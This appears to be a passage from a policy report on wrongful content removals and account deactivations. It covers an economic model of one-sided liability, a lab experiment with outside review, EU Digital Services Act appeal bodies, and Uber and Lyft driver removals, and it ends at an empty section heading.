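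*How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes how YouTube took down Samantha Shokin's recording of a public-domain Bulgarian folk song after a company with about 500 YouTube channels claimed the recording. She sent two counter-notices. YouTube refused both, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the company, which didn't answer. The day after Gault's article appeared, IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) reported that the claim had been withdrawn. Publicity may have led to the withdrawal after her appeals failed, as with the Google account that went viral.

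### Why liability on one side removes too much

Grimmelmann and Zhang give a simple economic explanation for excessive removal. A platform that hosts an item earns revenue p from it, and society gets a benefit s. There is a probability λ that the item is harmful, in which case it does harm h to someone else. Society gains from hosting the item as long as

s > λh

A platform that has to pay for the harm, but captures only its own revenue, will host it as long as

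p > λh

The model assumes that p is always smaller than s, because a platform doesn't capture a video's full value to its creator and viewers. So the platform will always remove some material that society would want to keep. This follows the same threshold rule for false positives, with the platform's lost revenue as the cost of a wrong removal.

The platform can also pay c to find out for certain whether an item is harmful. Suppose a video earns the platform $1 and is worth $10 to society, an infringing video does $100 of harm, and a check costs $2. The table shows the best choice at each probability of infringement. The last two rows add a charge for wrong removals, which isn't part of Grimmelmann and Zhang's model.

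| | Leave up | Check first | Remove without checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for society | below 2.2% | 2.2% to 80% | above 80% |
| Platform pays only for harm | below 1% | never | above 1% |
| Platform also pays $9 for every wrong removal | below 2% | 2% to 80% | above 80% |
| Same charge, but only one wronged uploader in ten claims it | below 1.9% | never | above 1.9% |

In the second row, the platform removes a video that is 98% likely to be lawful, because even a lawful video earns the platform less than the check costs. A $9 charge for each wrong removal, equal to the part of the video's value that the platform doesn't capture, leads it to make nearly the same choices that would be best for society. But the charge has very little effect if only one wronged uploader in ten claims it, and real uploaders seldom complain.

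The platform's choices also depend on how much a video earns it. Even with no charge for wrong removals, the platform would check a video that earned it $5 if the video was between about 2% and 60% likely to infringe. This fits the pattern in account bans, where the accounts worth most to the platform get the most careful review. Fiala and Husovec suggest that Google contests many European requests to remove search results under the "right to be forgotten" for a similar reason, because gaps in the results make its search engine a worse product.

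A notice helps the platform if the claimant has already checked whether the material infringes, but claimants can send notices without checking. If they complain about everything, a notice is no evidence that the material infringes, yet the platform is still liable for ignoring it. Grimmelmann and Zhang conclude that the system can then end up in the situation shown in the second row of the table.

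### The experiment

Fiala and Husovec tested a charge of this kind on 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, without mentioning copyright to them. One student, in the platform's role, had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering yes stood for removing the material, and answering no stood for keeping it. Half of the mazes had a solution, so a platform that removed everything would have been right half the time. The second student, in the creator's role, could study the same maze for 30 seconds. Both started each round with 10 tokens, and five tokens were worth one euro.

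| Event | Effect on the platform | Effect on the creator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform removes, rightly or wrongly | none | loses 4 |
| Platform wrongly keeps | 10% more risk of losing all earnings from that set of five rounds | none |
| Creator sends a counter-notice | loses 1 if it gets through and the platform won't change its answer | pays 2 |
| Creator complains to the outside body and wins | pays the creator 8 and must change its answer | pays 5 and receives 8; if the platform had removed, also recovers the 4 |
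| Creator complains to the outside body and loses | none | pays 5 |

A counter-notice had only a 25% chance of reaching the platform, which could then reconsider. This imitated how little attention platforms give to counter-notices. Everyone played the first half, 15 rounds, without an outside body. In the second half, 76 of the students played with one, a computer program that always had the right answer, while the other 72 continued without one.

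Wrongly keeping something cost the platform about 5 tokens on average, because it had a 10% chance of losing roughly 50. Without the outside body, wrongly removing something cost it nothing, so its best strategy when in doubt was to remove. If every wronged creator complained and won, a wrong removal would cost 8 tokens, and the platform should remove something only when it was more than about 62% (8/13) sure that removal was correct.

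If the platform wouldn't back down, a creator paid 7 tokens for the counter-notice and complaint and gained 12 by winning, so an appeal was worth starting only with at least a 58% chance of success. Shavell proposed this kind of fee to sort good appeals from bad ones.

These are the results from the second half.

| | No outside body | With outside body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong removals, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
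| Wrong decisions to keep, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that drew a counter-notice | 12% | 44% |
| Platforms that changed their answer when a counter-notice got through | 1 of 7 | 17 of 30 |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's profit per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's profit per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |
| Combined profit per round | 16.68 | 16.41 |

Without the outside body, 42% of first decisions were wrong, and 72% of those errors were removals. Creators also learned to contest fewer removals, sending counter-notices against 20% of them in the first half but only 12% in the second. The outside body shifted money from platforms to creators, and the small fall in their combined profit was not statistically significant.

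Students in the platform's role kept about a third of the material even when removing it would have been free. They may have cared about getting the answer right, or about the person on the other side. A company that automates its removals may care less about both, so real platforms could favor removal more than these students did.

### Where the improvement came from

Charging platforms for wrong removals is meant to make their first decisions more accurate. In the experiment, 37% of first decisions were wrong when the outside body was available, against 42% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. The platforms' own second reviews lowered the error rate to 36%, and the outside body then lowered it to 25%. The outside body's rulings therefore account for about 11 points of the 17-point drop from 42%.

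First decisions did improve on the easier mazes, where the share of correct answers was 74% with the charge and 61% without it. The share was about the same in both groups on the harder mazes, which the students didn't have time to solve however careful they were. Unlike the students, a real platform could hire more reviewers or give them more time, so the experiment may understate how much a charge would improve first decisions.

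The charge mainly changed which mistakes platforms made in their first decisions. Wrong removals fell significantly, while wrong decisions to keep material up rose from 12% to 18%, just short of statistical significance. Creators almost never challenged decisions that favoured them, so most of the errors that remained after appeals must have been infringing material that stayed up. Shavell's warning about appeals that only one side can bring applies here, because the game had no player for the copyright holder. The combined profit also leaves out the copyright holder's losses.

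The comparison between the two groups is also more favourable than the comparison over time. The students who got the outside body already had 70% correct outcomes beforehand, and their rise to 75% wasn't statistically significant. Fiala and Husovec argue that platforms without the outside body got worse because they learned from experience that care wasn't rewarded. But the mazes may also have got harder. In a separate online survey, most people could solve seven of the mazes from the first half but only three from the second. Comparing the two groups within the second half should avoid this problem, so the 17-point difference is the better estimate.

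### If the outside body can be wrong, or ignored

Real disputes about parody or ownership have no correct answer programmed in advance. Fiala and Husovec defend their assumption by pointing to internet domain names, where expert panels settle ownership disputes. Of 700 panel decisions in one sample, only five were recorded as going to court. This is weak evidence that the panels were right, since the losing parties may have found a lawsuit too expensive.

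Still, the result would hold even if the outside body sometimes made mistakes. Creators brought 90 complaints and won 58. If the body had been wrong 10% of the time, it would have missed about six of the platforms' errors and wrongly reversed about three correct decisions. Correct outcomes would have fallen from 75% to about 73%, assuming the same people complained.

The body's errors could do more damage by attracting bad complaints. In the experiment, a creator who knew the removal was correct would gain from complaining only if the body were wrong more than 58% of the time. If the material were worth 40 tokens to the creator instead of 4, that threshold would fall to 15%. A commercial pirate might well complain at that error rate, and a fee high enough to deter him would deter honest creators too.

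The effect of the charge also depends on the share of notices that are correct. If 90% were correct, a platform with the experiment's payoffs could remove all the reported content without checking it, because 90% is well above the 62% threshold. The charge would then compensate the wronged creators who complained but give the platform little reason to check first.

The result depends more on the assumption that platforms must obey rulings. If platforms ignored half of the rulings against them, neither changing their answer nor paying, correct outcomes would drop to about 70%, assuming creators kept complaining at the same rate. Creators would probably complain less, because even one with a perfect case would have only a 50% chance of getting anything, which is below the 58% that makes a complaint worthwhile.

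The experiment also protected platforms from any further penalty once the outside body had ruled. In practice, a copyright holder might sue a platform that restored a video on the body's orders, giving the platform good reason to resist. The European Commission's draft of the Digital Services Act made outside bodies' decisions binding and required platforms to reimburse users who won, but Article 21 of the final law lets platforms reject the decisions.

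## European users' right to an outside review of platform decisions

When a platform removes a post or suspends an account in the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles the user to an explanation, a free appeal inside the platform, and a review by an outside body at the platform's expense. The platform can reject the outside body's decision, so the results so far show how much charging platforms for reviews achieves when the decisions aren't binding.

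### Reasons, complaints and outside bodies

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that restricts a post or an account has to tell the user why, whether software was involved, and how to challenge the decision. The German regulator received 3,321 submissions in 2025, and heise online's *DSA Report* lists inadequate explanations for account suspensions among the main complaints.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The Act doesn't specify how much checking they must do, which matters at a company like Meta that has given AI much of its appeals work. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so these appeals can correct false negatives as well as false positives.

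Article 21 lets users take a dispute to any outside body that a national regulator has certified for that kind of case. There were eleven such bodies by September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The Czech regulator, CTU, explains in *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* that a body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in a complex case, and that the user can still go to court. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith, but the European Commission confirms that the bodies can't impose a binding settlement.

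The table shows who pays.

| | Body decides for the user | Body decides for the platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's fee (zero or nominal) | Platform refunds it | User bears it |
| User's other reasonable costs | Platform refunds them | User bears them |
| Body's fee to the platform | Platform pays | Platform pays, if the body charges one |

A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. Article 21, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars the review body from charging a platform more than the review costs the body.

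Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body that handles disputes about social media, charges platforms €95 per case, according to heise online. It announced a €5 fee for users but never collected it. An Italian body dropped a planned €10 fee, and the Hungarian regulator abolished a similar fee in March 2026. As Sullivan and colleagues explain, users choose which body hears their dispute, so a body that charges users will lose them to free alternatives.

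The result is quite different from the Commission's 2020 draft, which followed the copyright experiment and would have charged users more than a nominal fee and made platforms pay only when they lost. Most platforms now pay whether they win or lose. A possible exception is Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September and says platforms will pay when it decides against them.

### Millions of reversals inside the platforms

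Users contested 165 million decisions through internal complaints in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports that very large platforms filed on a common template for July to December 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million, or 39%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't disclose the outcomes.

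Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate, but it covers only decisions that users complained about, so it depends on who complains. The rise from 30% to 39% doesn't show that platforms became less accurate. TikTok, which reversed 46%, accounts for a third of the later total. YouTube reversed fewer than 10% of complaints, perhaps because it makes fewer mistakes, receives weaker complaints, or reviews them less generously. In the same six months, YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which Article 23 allows. These suspensions, like YouTube's warnings in copyright disputes, may deter some honest users too.

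Internal complaints still lead to far more corrections than outside reviews do. Maynard counts 6,641 outside decisions against platforms in those six months, about one for every 2,700 internal reversals. The internal reversals can't all be attributed to the DSA, since many platforms already offered appeals before it applied.

### What the Appeals Centre could examine

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 gives the most detailed account of outside review. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, found about 12,400 of them eligible, and made more than 10,200 decisions. In each eligible case, it asks the platform for the content in dispute. If the platform does not provide it within 30 days, the Centre can make a *default decision* in the user's favour without examining who was right.

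Default decisions made up 72% of the total, or 7,378. The Centre examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. This rate varied widely by type of dispute.

| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after examining the content | Platform overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account suspended | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Post removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
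| Reported post left up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |

Nearly three-quarters of the decisions the Centre could examine were about posts that platforms had left up. This is partly because anyone can open a link to a live post, so the platform can't prevent a review by withholding the content. Three organizations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of these disputes. The 59% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often platforms wrongly punish their users.

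Outside review works least well for suspensions, which do the most damage. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Across all platforms, only about 50 suspended users won a decision based on the evidence. The 35% overturn rate may also understate the errors, because platforms could have withheld files that made them look bad. They may equally have sent whichever files they could find.

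The Centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. A user like Athenia Rodney, whom Meta banned over such material after hackers seized her accounts, couldn't have used it even if she lived in the EU. The Hungarian body also rejected cases in which a suspension followed a hack, saying there was no separate decision to challenge.

In Maynard's tally, outside bodies found against the platforms in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided. Maynard suggests that the strongest cases may be the ones that reach an outside body, or that platforms may be too generous to themselves in internal reviews. Default decisions also help explain the high rate. If we count the Appeals Centre's default decisions as losses for the platform, it found against platforms in 88% of the disputes it decided, and in most of those cases nobody examined the content.

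### Who follows the decisions

The best figures on compliance come from User Rights, a Berlin-based body that asks platforms what they did after each decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, reports that platforms ended up handling the content as the body recommended in 64.9% of cases. The rate was near 90% at TikTok but about 13% at Meta.

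This measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform didn't have to change anything. A narrower measure counts only cases in which complainants got what they wanted, either because the platform conceded early or because it complied with a decision against it. These made up 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. But a platform that receives many hopeless complaints will score badly on the narrower measure.

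The Appeals Centre gets no consistent information about what platforms do with its decisions, though it knows of some they followed. In March 2026, for example, Meta restored an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who had blurred the image to comply with Meta's rules. By August 2025, Meta had carried out about 100 of the Centre's reversals, according to Hong of Courthouse News. But the Centre made more than 1,000 decisions in disputes from the three hate-speech organizations, and it knows of only a handful that platforms followed.

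### Why a €95 fee changes so little

TikTok and Meta are subject to the same fee rules, so the fee can't easily explain why only one of them usually follows User Rights' decisions. A platform owes €95 for each eligible dispute a user brings to the Appeals Centre, whether or not it sends the Centre the content or follows the decision. A platform that cared only about its costs would send nothing and ignore the decision to save some staff time.

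Default decisions are a sensible response to missing evidence, much as a court may draw conclusions against someone who withholds a document. Withholding a document from a court is risky because the loser has to obey the judgment, but a platform that loses by default can leave the account suspended.

The fee could still give platforms a reason to avoid disputes in the first place. In the second half of 2025, platforms rejected about 27.6 million internal complaints, and users brought 14,989 outside disputes. At €95 each, those disputes would cost €1.4 million, which puts the incentive at about five cents per rejected complaint. The true figure may well be lower, since the dispute bodies turn away many disputes as ineligible.

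Suppose a platform could give every rejected complaint one more human review for €4, that this review found every error, and that 30% of the rejections were wrong. The fees the platform avoided would cover the cost of these reviews if 14% of the wronged users would otherwise go to an outside body. Even if wronged users brought every outside dispute, only about 0.2% of them would currently be doing so.

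Platforms can influence that share because they have to tell users about the outside bodies. Each user they inform may cost them €95. Appeals Centre Europe reports that platforms have made no progress in informing users clearly. TikTok said in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but it didn't respond when the bodies followed up in December.

It would be difficult to raise the fee enough to matter under the current law. Shavell's charge for an uncorrected error might be well over €1,000 for a suspended account, but Article 21 ties the fee to the review body's costs, regardless of how much the user has lost.

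Charging platforms only when they lose would give them a reason to send the content. If a default decision counted as a loss and cost the platform €95, sending the content would save it €39 on average, and €62 in a suspension case, at the Appeals Centre's overturn rates. The platform still wouldn't have to comply with the decision, and the body would earn money only by ruling against it, which worried the Financial Ombudsman Service.

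Some platforms correct mistakes once a dispute begins. User Rights passes the complainant's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider, and platforms conceded at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. One platform conceded in more than half of its cases, and another in about 2%. How a platform chooses to handle disputes seems to matter more than the fee.

### The platforms' objections

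Five cents per rejected complaint is trivial, but €95 is a lot to spend on one post. If an account earns a platform €4 a month, the fee equals about two years of revenue from that account. The price is not obviously excessive for the work, though. ADR Center's *Service Fees*, the Italian body's price list, describes a complex case as one that needs outside expertise or more than two hours of professional work.

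Platforms object more strongly to paying even when they were right. CCIA Europe's *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) raises this objection on behalf of the technology industry and asks for bodies with proven expertise. Sullivan and colleagues, who write from their experience with a partnership of platforms, argue that fees meant to improve quality now encourage quantity. They have an interest, but their argument is sound, because a user with a 5% chance of winning may as well try when complaining is free.

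Nearly half of the disputes sent to the Appeals Centre were ineligible, and User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received. About half of those rejections were because the case fell outside the scope of Article 21. These high numbers are partly due to confusing rules, and the platform wasn't necessarily right just because a body couldn't hear the case.

Some platforms also face technical difficulties in tracing a moderation decision through their own systems, let alone sending the file to several outside bodies. The Austrian body, RTR, reported that a complicated process for registering with platforms hindered about 44% of its admissible cases. In 2025, YouTube objected that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and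 YouTube has begun sending content.

When reviewing a suspension, the Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but most of the eligible suspensions were for breaches of "account policies". If a platform suspended someone for running several fake accounts, for example, no single post would show whether the platform was right. The reviewer might need login records instead, which are more sensitive and harder to interpret.

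These difficulties don't excuse all of the platforms' conduct. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes said they couldn't find content even though the user had supplied every detail the platforms had agreed was necessary. In other cases they sent only the short biography from the user's profile. TikTok's record with User Rights also suggests that a very large platform can make the system work if it wants to. Platforms can argue more convincingly that the law leaves their duties vague. Freshfields' *DSA decoded #8* (2025) discusses the practical trouble they have working out how to engage in good faith.

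### Bodies that live on disputes

An outside body relies on fees from disputes to pay its staff, and it competes with other bodies for users. The platform has to pay whichever body the user picks, so a body known for siding with users might attract more cases and more income. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service doesn't have to compete for complainants.

There is little evidence that this has corrupted decisions so far. User Rights found against platforms in 72.1% of the cases it reviewed on their merits, compared with 59% at the Appeals Centre, but the two handle different mixes of disputes. The Appeals Centre doesn't always try to please complainants. It sided with the platform in about two-thirds of the suspensions it examined, and it agreed with all 19 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported under the rules on restricted goods.

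Default decisions worry us more, because a body could in principle fund itself from decisions that platforms ignore. If the Appeals Centre charged €95 for each default decision, they brought in about €700,000 over the year, for much less work than full reviews. The cap on fees should limit this risk if regulators enforce it, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that authorities review the fees User Rights charges. The Appeals Centre is a non-profit, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025), and has publicly pressed platforms to supply more content. It also started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press (2025).

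The bodies also vary in speed. HateAid (2025), a German organization, tested the complaint system between April 2024 and July 2025 and found serious deficiencies. A German summary of the results, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2512040016*, describes User Rights as fast and transparent but reports that RTR and the Maltese body ADROIT left cases open for months. If users had good information about speed, the faster bodies could attract more disputes, but few users are likely to bring enough disputes to compare them.

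### Enforcement and reform

The latest enforcement concerns internal complaints. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram couldn't explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. Meta has agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

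A text box could matter more than another €95 fee because it lets the user tell the reviewer, for example, that a violent picture came from a news report. A company that breaks a binding commitment can also be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which gives Meta a much stronger reason to comply.

The Commission has mostly gathered information on Article 21 itself. It discussed the subject with platforms and national regulators at a workshop in October 2026 and published an outside study, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, in November. The study identifies problems with eligibility, the exchange of case information, notices to users, fees and compliance. It recommends more consistent procedures and better cooperation, but doesn't assess whether any platform has broken the law. In the same year, ten of the dispute settlement bodies asked for official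 guidance on sharing content and on default decisions in the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector*.

The European Commission has also begun a wider review of the DSA. On 4 December it invited evidence on several parts of the Act, including internal complaints and outside dispute settlement. Responses are due by 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

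Regulators may not have to wait for new legislation. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) notes that Article 35 already lists following the dispute settlement bodies' decisions among the ways very large platforms can reduce systemic risks. Hughes runs the Appeals Centre and so has an interest in its decisions being followed, but a long record of ignored decisions could be useful evidence for a regulator. Regulators may find it even easier to act when platforms withhold the disputed content. Article 21 lets a platform disagree with a decision, but it is hard to see how a platform is engaging in good faith if it repeatedly refuses to send evidence it could provide.

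## Ride-hailing drivers removed from the app

Uber and Lyft can lock out a driver as easily as Instagram can suspend a user, but their mistakes can do more harm. A driver may lose a full-time income if the company wrongly removes (or *deactivates*) them, and a dangerous driver the company fails to remove may assault a passenger. The company bears only part of either loss. Driver turnover is also high, so ride-hailing is a good case for studying what happens to appeals when the affected people are easy to replace.

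### How drivers lose access

Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* describes many ways drivers can be removed. The table lists the main ones, with one way each could lead to the removal of an honest driver.

| Trigger | What the company looks at | How an honest driver could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity check | A new selfie against the profile photo | Bad light or a changed appearance |
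| Documents | Licence, insurance and vehicle papers | A genuine paper that looks altered |
| Background check | Driving and criminal records | An accident that was someone else's fault |
| Rating | Average of the last 500 ratings | Prejudiced riders |
| Complaint | The rider's report, sometimes with phone sensor data | A rider who wants a refund |
| Fraud detection | Signs of padded trips, fake accounts or GPS tampering | A long detour around a closed road |

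Uber doesn't say which of these steps software completes alone. It uses both automated systems and human specialists to detect fraud, and says that in the United States manual reviews "will always play a role". It promises that there will always be a manual review in Italy, but only "where possible" in Ghana. Drivers can't tell from these statements how closely a reviewer will look.

Averaging ratings gives drivers some protection against a single malicious rider. The Independent Drivers Guild, a New York drivers' organization that Uber has partly funded, told the city council that nearly half of removed drivers had ratings below 4.75 out of 5, according to Work-Bites' *NYC Drivers Push for Protections Against App Company 'Deactivation'*. A driver with otherwise perfect scores would need 32 one-star ratings among the last 500 to fall that low. But one serious complaint can be enough to get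 a driver removed.

Uber acknowledges that people sometimes make false accusations, often to get a refund, and says it disregards allegations from customers it has identified as doing this. This filter should work well against someone who complains every week, but it probably can't detect a person's first false accusation.

### The company's own appeal

In 2016, Uber admitted in *Growing and growing up* that it had no process for appealing a removal, although more than 450,000 Americans drove with the app each month. Drivers can now appeal in the app's Review Center, which shows the reason for the removal and accepts videos, photos and documents. Uber's *Fairness in the driver seat* says a person evaluates every appeal. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), drivers there have 30 days to appeal, and Uber promises a decision within 14 days in most cases.

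At Lyft, the safety team contacts the rider and any witnesses and checks messages and route data. If the driver appeals, another member of the same team reviews the evidence, according to Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers*. The second reviewer may notice something the first missed, but both work for the company that made the decision.

Uber generally treats a failed background check as a loss of eligibility rather than a deactivation, so drivers can't appeal it through the Review Center. Yet these cases can include some of the easiest errors to correct. The *2021 Annual Narrative Report* of Drivers Union, which represents drivers in Seattle, found that background checks were at first the most common cause of unwarranted removals there. A common example was an accident on a driver's record that was not the driver's fault.

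Complaints are harder to review because the company often has only the rider's word against the driver's. It also has a good reason to withhold details, since a driver who can identify the rider might retaliate. In June 2025 Uber began telling drivers when someone complains about them. A notice might say that a rider reported inappropriate personal questions on a certain date, and the driver can then reply. A driver with a dashboard camera needs the date to find the right recording. In the New York survey discussed below, 42% of drivers whom Uber had removed over complaints said they didn't know when the alleged incident had happened. As with bank closures, secrecy makes a review less likely to find the error.

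Uber has a better way to check accusations of driving on drugs. A driver at risk of permanent removal over such an accusation can take a drug test, and Uber pays for it whatever the result. Like the quick checks for card payments, the test helps to separate the innocent from the guilty, though a cannabis test can come back positive long after the effects have worn off.

Speed is weak evidence that an appeals process works well. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Josh Gold, Senior Director of Public Policy & Communications* (2024), Uber resolves 95% of disputed removals within 72 hours. But rejections count as resolutions, and a reviewer can reject an appeal much faster than they can find a witness.

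### How easily a company can replace a driver

Most new drivers don't stay long. *Chicago Ridehail Charts* (2026), based on the city's trip records, finds that in recent years fewer than 20% of drivers have lasted more than a year. Among those active in June 2026, the median time since starting was eight months. The charts sample one Thursday a month and can't show breaks in a driver's work. The Rideshare Guy's *7 reasons why Uber and Lyft drivers are quitting rideshare* cites an older study by Stanford researchers, done with Uber, in which 68% of drivers had quit after six months.

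High turnover lowers L, the operator's loss from an uncorrected error, for a typical newcomer. That driver would soon have left anyway, so the company loses only a few months of commission, and it already has a recruitment operation that brings in thousands of people. But the company has to pay for that recruitment, which raises L for a driver who would have stayed for years. The companies don't seem to publish what they spend to recruit each driver, so the example below assumes a figure.

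The driver's loss is easier to estimate. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group, put the earnings of 34,900 Colorado drivers at $61 million in April 2025, or about $400 a week each. Worldwide, Uber paid 8.8 million drivers $20.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025, or about $180 a week each, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*. Both averages include people who drive for only a few hours, so a full-time driver stands to lose more.

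Many drivers have also borrowed to do the job. In the New York survey, 88% of respondents had bought a car for it, and the loan payments continue after the income stops. Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023), a survey of 810 current and former California drivers, found that 18% of removed drivers lost their car and 12% lost their home. A drivers' organization ran the survey, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, but such losses are plausible for anyone with little money left after rent.

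A removed driver can't always switch to a competitor. In citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Zubin Soleimany, Staff Attorney from New York Taxi Works Alliance* (2024), a lawyer for a drivers' group said that removal by one company can lead to removal by others, closing off 80–85% of the New York market. Uber says it shares account information with other companies only for the most serious safety incidents. When one removal leads to others, the first company's mistake costs the driver much more, at no extra cost to that company.

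Suppose a driver earns the company $100 a week in commission. When drivers are plentiful, others immediately take over 90% of her trips, and the company finds a replacement in two weeks for $100. Losing her costs the company $120. In a shortage, others take over only 20% of her trips, a replacement takes eight weeks, and the company has to offer a $600 signing bonus. Losing her then costs $1,240.

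An extra driver can sometimes cost a ride-hailing company more than they bring in. In 2024, Uber and Lyft temporarily locked working New York drivers out of their apps. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (2024) accused them of trying to avoid a rule that makes them pay drivers for time between trips. A company that is locking out its own drivers has little reason to quickly reinstate one it removed by mistake.

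The city's limits on vehicle licences should have the opposite effect, but only if passengers need all the drivers the companies already have. Drivers are then hard to replace, because a company can't easily put more cars on the road. The lockouts suggest that in 2024 passengers often didn't need that many drivers. Streetsblog New York City's *Judge Blocks City From Its Plan to Issue Unlimited EV Uber/Lyft Licenses* (2023) describes how a judge temporarily stopped the city from relaxing the limits for electric cars.

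### Do companies take more care in a shortage?

Ride-hailing companies were short of drivers in 2021, when passengers returned faster than drivers did. If the ease of replacing drivers matters as much as the example suggests, we would expect companies to have given appeals more attention that year. We know of no study that has tested this.

Uber and Lyft could use their own records to test whether reviewers take more care when drivers are scarce. They could compare similar appeals in cities with long and short passenger waits, measuring how long reviewers spent on each appeal and whether they looked at evidence beyond the original file. This would be a better test than comparing overturn rates before and during the shortage. During a shortage, a company would probably also remove drivers less readily, so those it did remove would be more clearly guilty. The overturn rate could then fall even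 if reviewers were taking more care.

### The cost of keeping a dangerous driver

As of 1 June 2026, Uber faced 3,571 lawsuits and Lyft 54 in federal litigation in San Francisco over alleged sexual misconduct by drivers, according to CTV News' *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law*. Counts of allegations in one court are a poor guide to which company is safer, but the risk of such lawsuits helps explain why a company might remove a driver on weak evidence.

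A complaint, even a false one, also makes it riskier for the company to keep the driver. *Uber and Lyft Sue NYC Over the Deactivation Law* (Tenenbaum, 2026) explains that an injured passenger can argue that the company knew or should have known the driver was a risk and kept him anyway. A reviewer who reinstates a driver therefore creates a record that a lawyer may use against the company years later.

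Suppose a driver guilty of what a serious complaint alleges has a 1% chance of causing a later incident that costs the company $500,000, so keeping him costs it $5,000 on average. Suppose also that reviewing an appeal costs $25, finds 80% of errors, and wrongly reinstates 5% of guilty drivers. The table applies the threshold rule and the rule for one appeal. In the bottom row, the company must also pay a wrongly removed driver for 13 weeks of lost earnings at $400 a week.

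| | Company's loss from a wrong removal | Remove the driver if the chance of guilt exceeds | Review appeals if the justified share exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers plentiful | $120 | 2.3% | 79% |
| Drivers scarce | $1,240 | 20% | 22% |
| Drivers plentiful, company pays lost earnings | $5,320 | 52% | 6% |

When drivers are plentiful, the company should remove a driver who is 97% likely to be innocent and ignore appeals even if three-quarters of them are justified. A driver shortage greatly changes both recommendations, even with the same complaint and evidence.

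The bottom row isn't necessarily best for society, because the company may not bear the full harm to passengers either. If keeping a guilty driver also caused passengers an average of $15,000 in uncompensated harm, the right threshold for removal would fall from 52% to 21%. A fair process for drivers has to take the risk to future passengers seriously.

Uber and Lyft both say they also lose when they remove drivers by mistake. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) quotes Lyft as saying that "unnecessary deactivations negatively impact our business model". Uber says it is strongly motivated to keep drivers on the platform. These claims are probably true of most drivers most of the time, since each driver brings in commission. But avoiding a $120 loss doesn't justify spending much on an investigation, particularly if wrongly reinstating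 a driver could cost thousands.

The argument is strongest for experienced drivers, and Uber says it may consider a driver's time on the platform except in serious incidents. Yet more than four-fifths of the removed drivers in the New York survey said they had driven for the apps for over five years. Either the companies' interest in keeping experienced drivers didn't prevent their removal, or the survey mainly reached long-time drivers, who had more to lose.

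Uber also objects to the cost of reviewing old cases. It sued to stop a New York City law on driver removals, and a federal judge blocked the law in July 2026 (Wiessner, 2026, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law*). Quartz (2026) reports that Uber said in its complaint that the law could allow more than 12,000 drivers removed since July 2019 to request reinstatement, and that reviewing so many cases would be deeply burdensome. Even at $500 a case, reviewing all 12,000 would cost about $6 million, which Uber could easily afford. Uber also worries that old records may be missing and that it might have to take back dangerous people, and these concerns seem more serious.

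### Three New York figures that can all be true

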